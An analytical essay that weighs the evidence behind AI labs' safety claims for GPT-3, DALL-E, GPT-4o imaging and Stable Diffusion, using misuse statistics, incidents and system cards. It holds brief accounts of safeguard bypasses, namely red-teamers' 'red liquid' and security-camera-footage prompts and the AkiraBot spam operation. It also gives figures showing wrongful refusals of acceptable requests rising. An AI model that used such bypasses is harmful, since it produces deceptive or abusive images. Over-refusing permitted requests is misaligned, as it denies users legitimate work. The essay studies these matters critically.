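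The GPT-3 beta was a fairly good guide to what the public would do with an approved application, but a poor guide to what a hostile developer would do with the API itself. Closed trials are usually criticized for excluding the people most likely to misuse the system. That criticism applies only partly here, because OpenAI had not vetted AI Dungeon's players, and they behaved much as an unvetted public might. But the players could reach GPT-3 only by typing into the game. Developers with direct access could write programs that sent requests continuously, and OpenAI had screened those developers before letting them in.

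OpenAI's claim to know the forms of misuse has held up well, at least for misuse that someone was in a position to notice. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises a threat report in which OpenAI described romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Political manipulation was still one kind of abuse among several, as the company had found in 2022. OpenAI chose the cases in the threat report, so it is not an independent check. AkiraBot, a spam campaign that outside researchers uncovered, fits the same pattern.

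### The end of application review

OpenAI removed the second check within a year of removing the first. According to its change log, developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. Between those dates, they could launch as soon as they had submitted a registration form, provided they also sent OpenAI an identifier for each of their users.

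Many developers were pleased with the new process. One contributor to *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained of long delays under the old system, despite the two working days promised on the form. Another was wary of spending months on a product and learning only after launch that it broke a rule.

In March 2023, OpenAI said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that better automated monitoring had made the change possible. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson gave a second reason, that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps".

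The second reason, the high approval rate, is weaker than it sounds. A high rate could mean that nearly all developers were harmless and the review was unnecessary, but it could also mean that the review put off bad applicants, or that the form's questions led careless ones to add safeguards before they applied. OpenAI offered no evidence of what rejected or deterred developers would have done, which it would have needed to choose between these explanations. It also had commercial reasons to drop the review. TechCrunch noted that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit, and that an automated system would let it approve more customers with less work.

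OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for a few customers, though ordinary applications still don't need it. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, companies need permission before they resell direct access to OpenAI's models or use them for national security or law enforcement.

### AkiraBot

AkiraBot was a program for spamming the websites of small businesses. Its operator was selling a search-engine optimisation service of doubtful quality, which was supposed to move sites up in search results. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, by researchers at the security company SentinelOne, described the program. The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) dates that report to April 2025.

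The program copied text from a target's website and sent it through the API to gpt-4o-mini, a later and much cheaper OpenAI model, with instructions to write a marketing message that named the site. It then got past the site's CAPTCHAs and posted the message through a contact form or chat window. Because every message was different, filters that look for repeated text were of little use.

Logs from January 2025 showed more than 80,000 sites successfully spammed and about 11,000 failures. Across all the logs, the program targeted more than 420,000 sites. OpenAI disabled the operator's API key after SentinelLABS reported it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the activity went unnoticed for four months. It may have been longer, since the earliest files date from September 2024 and SentinelLABS found signs of activity up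 to the time it published.

OpenAI had some excuse for missing the program, because each request on its own was for a polite sales message of the kind many legitimate firms send. Together, the requests were more suspicious, because every version of the program used one of the same two API keys to send nearly identical requests about unrelated websites. Only OpenAI could see this pattern, since each website saw just one message.

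The campaign did not depend entirely on OpenAI. SentinelLABS matched a spam comment from 2023 to the program's stored templates, so the operator was probably already sending spam before gpt-4o-mini existed. The marginal risk was that the model made the spam harder to filter, and nobody has measured how much harder.

AkiraBot is an indirect test of the 2021 decision because it came three years later, used another model, and followed changes to OpenAI's monitoring. It is more relevant to the decision to drop application review, because in 2021 the operator would still have needed permission to launch, or would have had to stay unnoticed within a quota. Price would also have been an obstacle. If each message took 500 tokens, including the instructions and the copied text, 80,000 messages would have used 40 million tokens. That would have cost $2,400 at the $60 per million that OpenAI quoted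 on its old review form for the largest GPT-3 model, and $80 at the March 2023 price of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Few spammers would have paid $2,400 for messages that most recipients delete, so the beta could not have shown OpenAI how spammers would behave when the same messages cost $80.

The AkiraBot case supports only part of the claim to "detect and respond" to misuse. OpenAI responded once somebody told it about AkiraBot, but it failed to detect the spam itself, even though it knew to look for this kind of abuse. The company had named spam as grounds for termination on the day the API opened, and had reported finding it in 2022.

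The 2021 claim about detection was never specific about how much misuse OpenAI would catch, so one missed operation can't refute it, and the record leaves it untested. But at least one substantial case counts against the claim, made in 2022 and 2023, that monitoring had become good enough to replace application review.

More could be said if OpenAI had published regular figures on safety incidents. In March 2022 it wrote that it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year", but it appears not to have published any for the API. Since February 2024 it has issued threat reports, which, according to Gizmodo, describe more than 40 networks, but these are selected cases. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act covers account closures on ChatGPT. Adler has called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, on mental-health risks. He pointed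 out that OpenAI's October 2025 figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users left out the earlier numbers that would have shown whether things were improving.

Even a complete count of closed accounts would leave out the abusers OpenAI missed. Operations that outsiders discover on their own could provide a rough estimate of the share it caught, if OpenAI disclosed which of them it already knew about. If researchers found 20 and OpenAI had already shut down 15 of them, its detection rate would be about 75 percent, or somewhat lower if both tend to find the same easy cases. AkiraBot would count as a miss, because its key still worked when the researchers contacted OpenAI.

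## Violation rates and filters in OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI appears never to have published a misuse rate for GPT-3, but it did publish one for DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions and can also edit a picture or make variations of it. OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 in April 2022, kept the model on its own servers, and widened access in four steps over the next seven months.

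| Date in 2022 | Who had access | What OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | The need to learn what the model could do |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list | A violation rate, better text filters, and a request not to share realistic faces |
| 20 July | 1 million more people, invited over several weeks | More accurate filters, a block on uploads of realistic faces, and monitoring |
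| 28 September | Anyone who signed up where the service was available | More robust filters and new ways of detecting misuse |
| 3 November | Developers, through an API | Built-in filters and lessons from 3 million users |

OpenAI gave a figure on misuse only for the May step. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), which announced the million invitations, described better filters but gave no measurements of them. The September announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), did the same. So the evidence became vaguer as the number of users grew from hundreds to millions.

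### The violation rate of May 2022

By 18 May 2022, users had made more than 3 million images. Joanne Jang (2022) reported in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had flagged less than 0.05 percent of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. Multiplying the two figures gives a confirmed violation rate of under 0.015 percent of downloaded or publicly shared images.

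The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied this rate to all 3 million images and concluded that 450 of them broke the rules. That calculation is unsound because the rate covered only images that users had downloaded or shared, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many those were. If users downloaded or shared a quarter of the images, or 750,000, there were at most about 112 confirmed violations among them.

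The 450 figure may therefore be much too high as a count of confirmed violations. As a count of all forbidden images, it may be much too low, because it leaves out those that users never downloaded or shared and those that the detector missed. OpenAI did not publish the share of violations that its detector caught. If the detector caught one in five, the true rate among downloaded and shared images could have been as high as 75 in 100,000.

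The rate also does not measure how often people tried to misuse DALL-E 2, because requests blocked by a filter produced no picture to count. The May figures therefore could not show that there were few attempts at misuse, although The Decoder later wrote that they had. Enforcement affected the rate too. Users who lost their accounts after one confirmed violation could not produce more, so slower reviewing would have raised the rate even if nobody's intentions had changed.

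When OpenAI opened sign-up in September, 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day. At the May rate, that would mean up to 300 confirmed violations a day if users downloaded or shared every image, and reviewers would have had up to 1,000 flagged images to check. By November, daily output had doubled to 4 million images, which doubles both numbers. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the type of violation, because 300 sexual pictures of real people would do far more damage than 300 gory cartoons. OpenAI did not break the rate down by type.

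There is also little reason to expect the public to behave like the first users. OpenAI had chosen many of those users because it trusted them, and they stood to lose access that many other people were waiting for. It had also asked them not to share realistic faces. If the public broke the rules ten times as often, 2 million images a day could include 3,000 confirmed violations.

The May rate was reasonable evidence for adding at most 1,000 people a week, since OpenAI could stop if the next week's figures looked worse. It was weak evidence for open sign-up four months later, and OpenAI did not cite it then. The company was still monitoring DALL-E 2 and had presumably collected much more informative figures from a far larger group of users, but it didn't publish them.

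### The rule on real faces

OpenAI changed its rules on faces twice in 2022. At first it blocked only images of political figures and otherwise relied on asking users not to share any realistic faces. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed this request had limited harm, but she gave no evidence.

While DALL-E was still in closed testing, OpenAI began to let users share realistic faces of people who did not exist. According to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, OpenAI justified this with two new safeguards. The system rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, and blocked users from uploading photographs of faces to generate similar ones. In July OpenAI cited both safeguards when it invited a million people. In another post that summer, it wrote that these and other improvements had given it confidence to invite more users.

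In September OpenAI dropped the block on uploading faces, just over a week before it opened sign-up to everyone. In an email to users, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI credited "improvements in our safety system" and described several good uses, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used the tool to help patients visualise the results of an operation. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, with fewer false alarms.

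This substantially changed the case for wider access. In July OpenAI had treated the block on face uploads as a reason it was safe to admit a million newcomers. By the end of September the block was gone and anyone could sign up. OpenAI replaced it partly with a rule that users must have the consent of anyone in a photograph they upload. Unlike the block, the rule depended on users telling the truth, since OpenAI had no obvious way to check. The improved filters could stop somebody from undressing a colleague in a photograph, but perhaps not from placing the colleague at the scene of a riot. OpenAI published no test of how well the filters prevented either kind of image.

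Commercial pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to open sign-up. Stable Diffusion, a competing generator that anyone could download, had come out in August. OpenAI's announcement does not mention competition.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) reported no evidence of "large-scale misuse" of DALL-E 2 for misinformation or disinformation over the previous year. This is some evidence of safety, since OpenAI was in a good position to notice a large campaign on its own service. But the statement doesn't cover sexual images, harassment or fraud, or small-scale misuse such as one doctored photograph passed around an office. The harms that matter most for the face-editing decision are small and private, and the record is not enough to test OpenAI's claim to have minimised them.

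### Public figures in DALL-E 3

OpenAI examined early use of its next generator, DALL-E 3, more closely. It gave a prototype to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on the chat service Discord, then analysed more than 100,000 requests from the trial. Less than 2.6 percent of the images, or about 3,500, contained public figures, which implies a total of roughly 135,000 images. Some of the images of public figures came from requests that named no one, such as a request for "a famous pop-star".

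This share is more than 170 times the violation rate of May 2022, but users' behavior did not necessarily worsen by that much. OpenAI was now looking for one kind of content across a large set of requests, and the prototype lacked the finished product's safeguards. The comparison shows how much a rate depends on the method of counting.

In response to the trial, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to refuse more requests for images of public figures, extended its list of blocked names, and added a classifier to remove such images after generation. It then tested these changes on two sets of 500 prompts.

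The first set was 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5 percent of the prototype's images and in none of the launch version's. That is a good result, but that many prompts are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If each prompt produced one image and the true rate were 0.6 percent, a test of this size would still find no public figures about one time in twenty.

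For the other set, OpenAI picked requests by early users that were likely to produce images of public figures. At launch, about 0.7 percent of them still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of the requests, the image system blocked another 29 percent, and the rest produced images without public figures. Real users' requests got past the safeguards slightly more often than GPT-4's did, probably because they were less explicit; a list of blocked names doesn't catch a request that describes a celebrity without naming them.

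OpenAI's red-teamers found the same weakness. They could get pictures of public figures by using suggestive keywords, and get around restrictions on gore by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. They also produced realistic images of invented events, including political ones. When the system refused to make a misleading image or made an unconvincing one, asking for grainy security-camera footage sometimes worked. These were demonstrations, but they showed OpenAI before the launch how someone could make false news pictures.

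The system card also gives unusually detailed results for the classifier OpenAI built to catch sexual images after generation. Over several rounds of improvement, the share it caught rose from 73.5 to 93.9 percent on images from the early trial, and from 1.6 to 78.1 percent on 64 difficult images, many of which were offensive only in one small area. The best version still missed 14 of the difficult images and, in another test, wrongly flagged about 10 percent of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the difficult images would probably have blocked even more harmless ones.

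OpenAI's testers used DALL-E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the API, and the safeguards sometimes differed between the two. The examples in the system card come from ChatGPT. People using DALL-E 3 in another company's product might face different safeguards, a limitation of all this evidence that soon became important.

### The Taylor Swift images and Microsoft's tools

Microsoft was one of the first companies to build products on DALL-E. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) named two of these products, a graphic design app called Designer and an image tool in Bing. The announcement told developers they could "ship with confidence" because built-in safeguards, such as filters for hate symbols and gore, would handle the difficult parts of moderation.

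In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the message board 4chan and a group on the messaging app Telegram, where people were using Microsoft's Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft strengthened Designer's protections after 404 Media published its findings.

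The evidence that the Telegram group used Designer is stronger than the evidence that Designer made the pictures. 404 Media's original report, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, said that "at least one tool" the group used belonged to Microsoft, so the group may have used others too. According to another news report in the AI Incident Database, researchers later dated the first of the images on 4chan to 6 January, 11 days before they reportedly appeared on Telegram. The group may therefore have passed on images it had not made. The database's page on *Microsoft Designer* lists the app as a developer in the incident, which is more definite than 404 Media's wording supports. Microsoft's decision to change the app suggests that the loophole was real, whether or not it was used to make these pictures.

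If they did, the case shows how a sound test can miss later harm. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 produced no images of public figures when given GPT-4's prompts for them. That may have remained true in ChatGPT while people made such images in a Microsoft app with its own interface and safeguards. OpenAI's 2022 assurance to developers held up less well. It concerned an older model, so the Swift images don't strictly refute it, but one of the customers named in the announcement later had to add its own protections.

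Shane Jones, a Microsoft software engineer, had also warned the company. He wrote that in early December 2023, several weeks before the Swift images spread, he had discovered a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports his allegation that Microsoft's legal team blocked his attempts to alert the public.

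In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool based on DALL-E 3. He said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, but the company had refused. Microsoft replied that it had recommended he use its internal reporting channels, according to Fortune (2024).

Jones was most worried about harmful pictures that nobody had asked for. The television station WHDH reported that when he typed "car accident", some of the results included a sexualised image of a woman. Jones was only one tester and gave no count of how often the tool failed, so his findings can't establish a rate. They are consistent, however, with OpenAI's system card from five months earlier, which described how harmless prompts could lead the prototype to sexualise people, especially women.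 In one example, the prompt was about two men chasing a woman. After OpenAI added a step that steered the model away from such images, the problem still occurred on 0.7 percent of the prompts in a deliberately difficult test. It is unclear whether Microsoft's tool included the same step.

### Looser rules in ChatGPT

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator built into its GPT-4o model. The new generator was much better at producing realistic pictures, following detailed instructions and transforming uploaded photographs. OpenAI also loosened its rule on public figures. It had tried to prevent the DALL-E models from depicting them at all, but now it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless the person opted out, and blocked only certain kinds, such as erotic or hateful ones.

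OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) defended the change as useful for education, history, satire and political speech. Jang, who by then oversaw how OpenAI's models behave, argued more generally that employees of AI labs should not decide what other people may create (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*). These are arguments about values, and evidence on misuse can't settle them. But the change shifted work from OpenAI to the people depicted, who had to learn that they could opt out and then ask to do so.

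OpenAI's evidence came from tests on three sets of prompts. The company turned thousands of its red-teamers' conversations into an automated test and found that 2.9 percent led to an image that broke its rules. The rate was 2.5 percent for conversations that a model had written to probe each rule, and 6.8 percent for prompts meant to reflect real-world use.

The system did worst on the most realistic prompts, which is odd because attacks should be harder to stop than ordinary requests. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories, so they contained far more sensitive requests than normal traffic does. If so, 6.8 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT produced forbidden pictures. OpenAI did not explain the result, although it described these prompts as representative of what the system would encounter in use.

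In tests on the red-teamers' prompts, letting ChatGPT refuse requests, in addition to filtering images, cut harmful results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent. But the share of acceptable requests that the system wrongly refused rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

OpenAI kept a stricter rule for children. At launch, it did not let users edit uploaded realistic images of children, and a classifier checked every upload for them. In a test, the classifier recognised 97 percent of 1,113 such images and missed about 33. About one in five of the images it labelled as showing a child did not show one, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

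The next major upgrade, in April 2026, was ChatGPT Images 2.0. Free users could use the basic version, and developers could reach the model through the API, according to the news site index.vn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, if there were no safeguards. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those. The 27 they missed were 3.9 percent of the rule-breaking images and 0.9 percent of all the images.

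In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the filters missed 12.5 percent of the forbidden images, about three times the share in standard mode. Yet forbidden images that got through made up only 0.8 percent of the total, because the model had produced fewer of them to begin with. The first figure measures how well the filters work, and the second measures how often an attack succeeds.

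In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reported that forbidden images got through on 1.09 percent of hostile prompts with one of two newer models and 1.41 percent with the other, compared with 1.64 percent with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

| Date | Generator | Published figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Under 0.015% | Downloaded or shared images, counting only those that reviewers confirmed as violations |
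| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 prototype | Under 2.6% | Early users' images, counting those with public figures |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.9% | Red-teamers' conversations |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | 6.8% | Prompts meant to reflect real-world use |
| April 2026 | Images 2.0, standard mode | 0.9% | Images from hostile prompts |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5, better model | 1.09% | Hostile prompts |

These figures can't show whether OpenAI's generators became safer. Images 2.0 scored 0.9 percent in April and 1.64 percent in September, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test. OpenAI also changed its policy. In July 2022 it prohibited political content and any likeness of a public figure, so a realistic picture of a president would have counted as a violation, but in 2025 the same picture could be acceptable. A lab can therefore lower its violation rate by allowing more, even if people keep making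 the same pictures.

On the political prompts in the September 2026 test, forbidden images got through 0.35 percent of the time with one new model, 0.71 percent with the other and 1.06 percent with Images 2.0. Those percentages correspond to one, two and three images out of about 283, so chance could easily account for the differences. The test also counts an image as safe if it complies with the policy, even if it could deceive people. A realistic picture of a candidate at a rally that never took place might be harmless in a satirical article but damaging on the eve of a vote. OpenAI's filters check the request and the picture, but they can't check a caption that someone adds later.

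The test is more reassuring for sexual images, though that result depends heavily on the filters. The better of the two new models produced a harmless picture for only about 10 percent of sexual prompts. The safeguards blocked about 89 percent, and roughly one image in 193 got through. The proportions were nearly reversed for political prompts, which produced harmless pictures about 90 percent of the time.

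OpenAI wrote the test prompts and ran the grader for both 2026 system cards, and it warned that the results did not represent ordinary use. It has not published a rate for actual use, like the one from May 2022, for any of its generators in ChatGPT.

### Reports to the child-protection hotline

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC's hotline for child sexual abuse material are the largest public record of attempted misuse on its services. Chan Park (2024), an OpenAI policy executive, gave the 2024 figures in a letter to two senators. OpenAI published the 2025 figures in a report on child safety, and the latest are on its *Trust & transparency* page.

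| Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69 percent in the second. OpenAI opened its new image generator to users in March 2025, but the figures don't show whether the generator caused the first jump, because they don't separate pictures the generator made from pictures that users uploaded.

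OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company reports both uploads and requests. Some users upload existing abuse material to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it, while others upload it as part of a sexual role-play. These are serious crimes against the children in the pictures, but they don't require an image generator. The reports also include requests that OpenAI blocked. A large number of reports is therefore evidence both that people try to abuse the service and that OpenAI catches many of those who do.

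OpenAI may also have changed how it reports. Reports averaged more than three pieces of content each in early 2024 and about one a year later. OpenAI could have begun filing a separate report for each upload it detected, which would explain the drop, but it has not said so. It says that the same file can appear in several reports and that it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases. The 2025 count also left out the video app Sora, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, while the 2026 count may include it.

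NCMEC's data for all companies make it unlikely that most of OpenAI's reports concerned finished pictures from its generator. In 2025, NCMEC received about 7,000 reports about users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. Even if OpenAI had filed all of them, they would equal less than a tenth of the reports it filed in the first half of that year alone. The 7,000 figure is not a firm upper limit, because some reports that were too vague to classify may also have involved generation.

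Two larger groups in NCMEC's data are harder to interpret. More than 30,000 reports concerned users who uploaded an image and typed instructions to try to generate abuse material. Another 145,000 concerned people who used AI tools on existing abuse files without typing any instructions. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says the second group altered or manipulated the files, but NCMEC elsewhere uses the looser phrase "engage or alter", which might include uploading a file to a chatbot. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines both groups with the 7,000 into a total of 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That total is easy to misread as the number of cases in which an AI model produced an abusive picture.

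OpenAI also had less direct evidence about this kind of misuse before each release than about most others. American law prohibits creating child sexual abuse material, even in a safety test, so red-teamers can't try to make a generator produce it and count the failures. OpenAI has to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a classifier recognises children in ordinary photographs. It has supported changing the law to protect companies that do this work responsibly.

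The hotline reports can be traced to OpenAI with more certainty than the Swift images, because OpenAI filed the reports about accounts on its own services, but they can't be traced to its image generator in particular. NCMEC also describes people, often classmates of the victim, using "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Those images can't be traced to OpenAI's generator either, because NCMEC's report does not identify the models behind the apps.

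## A licence and a removable filter in Stable Diffusion

OpenAI could report people who tried to misuse its image generators because the generators ran on its servers. Stability AI, a London start-up, gave up that option on 22 August 2022, when it published the weights of an image generator called Stable Diffusion. The model did much the same job as DALL-E 2, but anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that "they released the whole thing". To show that this was safe, the company offered a licence, a filter that users could adjust, and some data from beta tests that it did not describe.

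### The release in August 2022

Stability AI developed the model with researchers from Runway, another start-up, and from LMU Munich, a German university. In the second week of August it gave the weights to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). This was a very short staged release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, the model was reportedly leaked on 4chan on 17 August, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry relies on a single news article, but the AI news site ActuIA also reported the leak.

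Five days later Stability AI published a slightly updated version for everyone. The announcement of that version doesn't mention the leak, though the company could have argued that the leak had made further restraint pointless, as people had argued about copies of GPT-2. Stability AI had already promised a public release "soon" in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which began the release to researchers.

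Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a licence that allowed commercial use but prohibited users from breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, or spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who shared the model or built a service on it had to pass on the licence too. The company told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility".

The filter was a classifier that checked pictures after the model had made them. Stability AI included it in the software by default and told users that its settings could be "readily adjusted". The company said the filter was meant to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". Such a filter spares users nudity they didn't ask for, but it doesn't protect other people when the user wants nudity.

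Stability AI also wrote that it had incorporated data from its beta tests. It did not disclose how many requests it had examined, how many had broken its rules or what it had changed as a result.

Neither the licence nor the filter could stop someone who ran Stable Diffusion at home from misusing it. Stability AI could not see the pictures, so it would learn of a breach only if the user published them, and would then have to identify the user. The licence also added little to criminal law, since someone willing to risk prison for making images of child abuse is unlikely to worry about breaking a software licence. The licence probably had more influence on companies that built products on the model, because they could be identified and had something to lose in a lawsuit.

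The filter ran on the user's own machine, and ActuIA noted that users could disable it. Even a perfectly accurate filter would have had no effect once a user turned it off, so accuracy tests like those OpenAI ran on DALL-E's filters would have been poor evidence that publishing the weights was safe.

Stability AI set stricter rules where it could enforce them. Its own website for the model blocked sexual and violent requests, but The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the downloadable version would have no such restrictions. If the beta testers worked under rules similar to the website's, their behaviour was weak evidence of how people would use the unrestricted version.

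### The arguments at the time

Stability AI defended open release mostly by pointing to its benefits. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a submission to the US House of Representatives, the company wrote that it wanted to make the technology "accessible to all" so that developers could adapt it and build new products. It compared image generators to paintbrushes and Photoshop, and argued that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage" of what they make.

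The company also defended open models on safety grounds. According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, they let researchers and authorities "look under the hood" and evaluate how a model works. In an interview with Innovation Origins, the company called a firm developing such technology without that transparency "a much more frightening scenario".

The comparison with paintbrushes is about who deserves the blame for a harmful picture. Stability AI may be right about that, but a release can cause a great deal of harm even if users deserve all the blame. The argument about inspection is more useful here because it includes the prediction that outsiders will find problems a closed company would have missed or hidden.

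Four days before the public release, ETCentric quoted a TechCrunch warning that publishing the components "leaves the door open to bad actors" who could train them on objectionable material. In September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to two White House officials about what she called an "unsafe release". In the letter, reproduced by Vote Smart, she asked them to consider export controls and argued that Stability AI knew or should have known what would happen. The harms she named, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, were child pornography, misinformation and disinformation.

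The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) dismissed Eshoo's letter, pointing to closed competitors with similar abilities, such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. That comparison did not address her main objection, which was that Stable Diffusion, unlike DALL-E 2, came without "any hard restrictions".

### Filtering the training data

Stability AI soon tried a safeguard that was harder to remove. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2022, barely three months after the first release (Meyer, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, 2022), and the company had removed pornographic images from its training data. A model trained without pornography is bad at producing it, and users can't fix that by changing a setting. They can restore some of the ability by fine-tuning the model, so the safeguard makes misuse harder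 but not impossible.

There is good evidence that the filtering worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) quotes a user of a dark web forum (one reached through anonymising software) who told other offenders that version 2.0 and later versions made it much harder to produce any kind of nude image. The user had no reason to exaggerate in Stability AI's favour, though one comment can't establish how much harder it became.

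The filtering did not affect earlier versions, which many people preferred. In December 2023 a Stanford report called one of them "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. "We can't take that back", Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told them. The report's author, David Thiel, urged reputable sites to stop offering such versions for download. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that more than a year later version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Download counts don't measure how people used the model, so most of those downloads may have been innocent.

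Stability AI correctly says that it did not release version 1.5; Runway did. In a later policy paper, Stability AI also credited version 1.0 to the Munich researchers and described itself as the sole developer only from late 2022. But it had announced the August release in its own name and recommended version 1.4 to the public, and that version also came before the filtering. The company therefore bears less responsibility for version 1.5 than for the version it launched itself.

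It later claimed that removing unsafe images from the training data "can help to prevent users from generating harmful images". This appears to have been borne out for the new versions, but it did not address the harm that followed, because people could keep using the old versions.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the list from across the web, and 404 Media reported that Stability AI helped pay for it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

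Thiel, the chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly used software that reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. He then looked for pictures similar to the matches and used classifiers to find more candidates. According to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the images to NCMEC without viewing them, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

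The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, about one for every 1.8 million entries in the list. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list and republished it in 2024 with 2,236 links removed, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. 404 Media quotes LAION as cautioning that many of the removed links were probably already dead.

It is unclear how much these images affected Stable Diffusion. A Stability AI spokesperson said the company had filtered LAION's data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), but nobody has published a count of the abuse images that remained. Thiel's team thought such images probably made models better at producing abusive pictures. But a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children could produce abusive pictures anyway. Removing the pornography, as Stability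 AI did for version 2.0, may therefore have mattered more than removing a few thousand illegal files.

The finding is more damaging to the evidence Stability AI had offered in August 2022, which included no audit of the training data. Such an audit was possible, as Google had shown with a LAION dataset it used to train its own generator, Imagen. Google's audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, which led the company to decide in 2022 not to make Imagen public. O'Brien and Hadero don't report that the audit found child abuse images.

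Thiel's study also gave fairly good support to the argument that openness lets outsiders find problems. He could search LAION-5B because it was public. LAION made this point in its defence, while accepting that its filters had missed illegal links. Fortune (2023) notes that Thiel's team scanned no other dataset, so the data behind closed models may contain similar images that outsiders can't look for. But Thiel's discovery came 16 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Developers could then clean the data for their next models, but they couldn't recall models people had already downloaded.

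### Counts of AI-generated abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, received its first reports of AI-generated images in 2023. For its October 2023 study, it examined a month of posts on one dark web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images. The IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and 12 analysts assessed the other 11,108. They judged that 2,562 were criminal and realistic enough to pass as photographs, and that another 416 were criminal under a separate British law that covers drawings and cartoons.

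About 15 percent of the images posted were therefore criminal, but the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had chosen a forum devoted to child abuse material, so that share can't be applied to AI images elsewhere. The number of recorded cases depended heavily on where analysts looked, and the IWF's ordinary hotline work produced a much smaller figure. It acted on 51 reports of AI-generated material in all of 2023, not counting the forum study.

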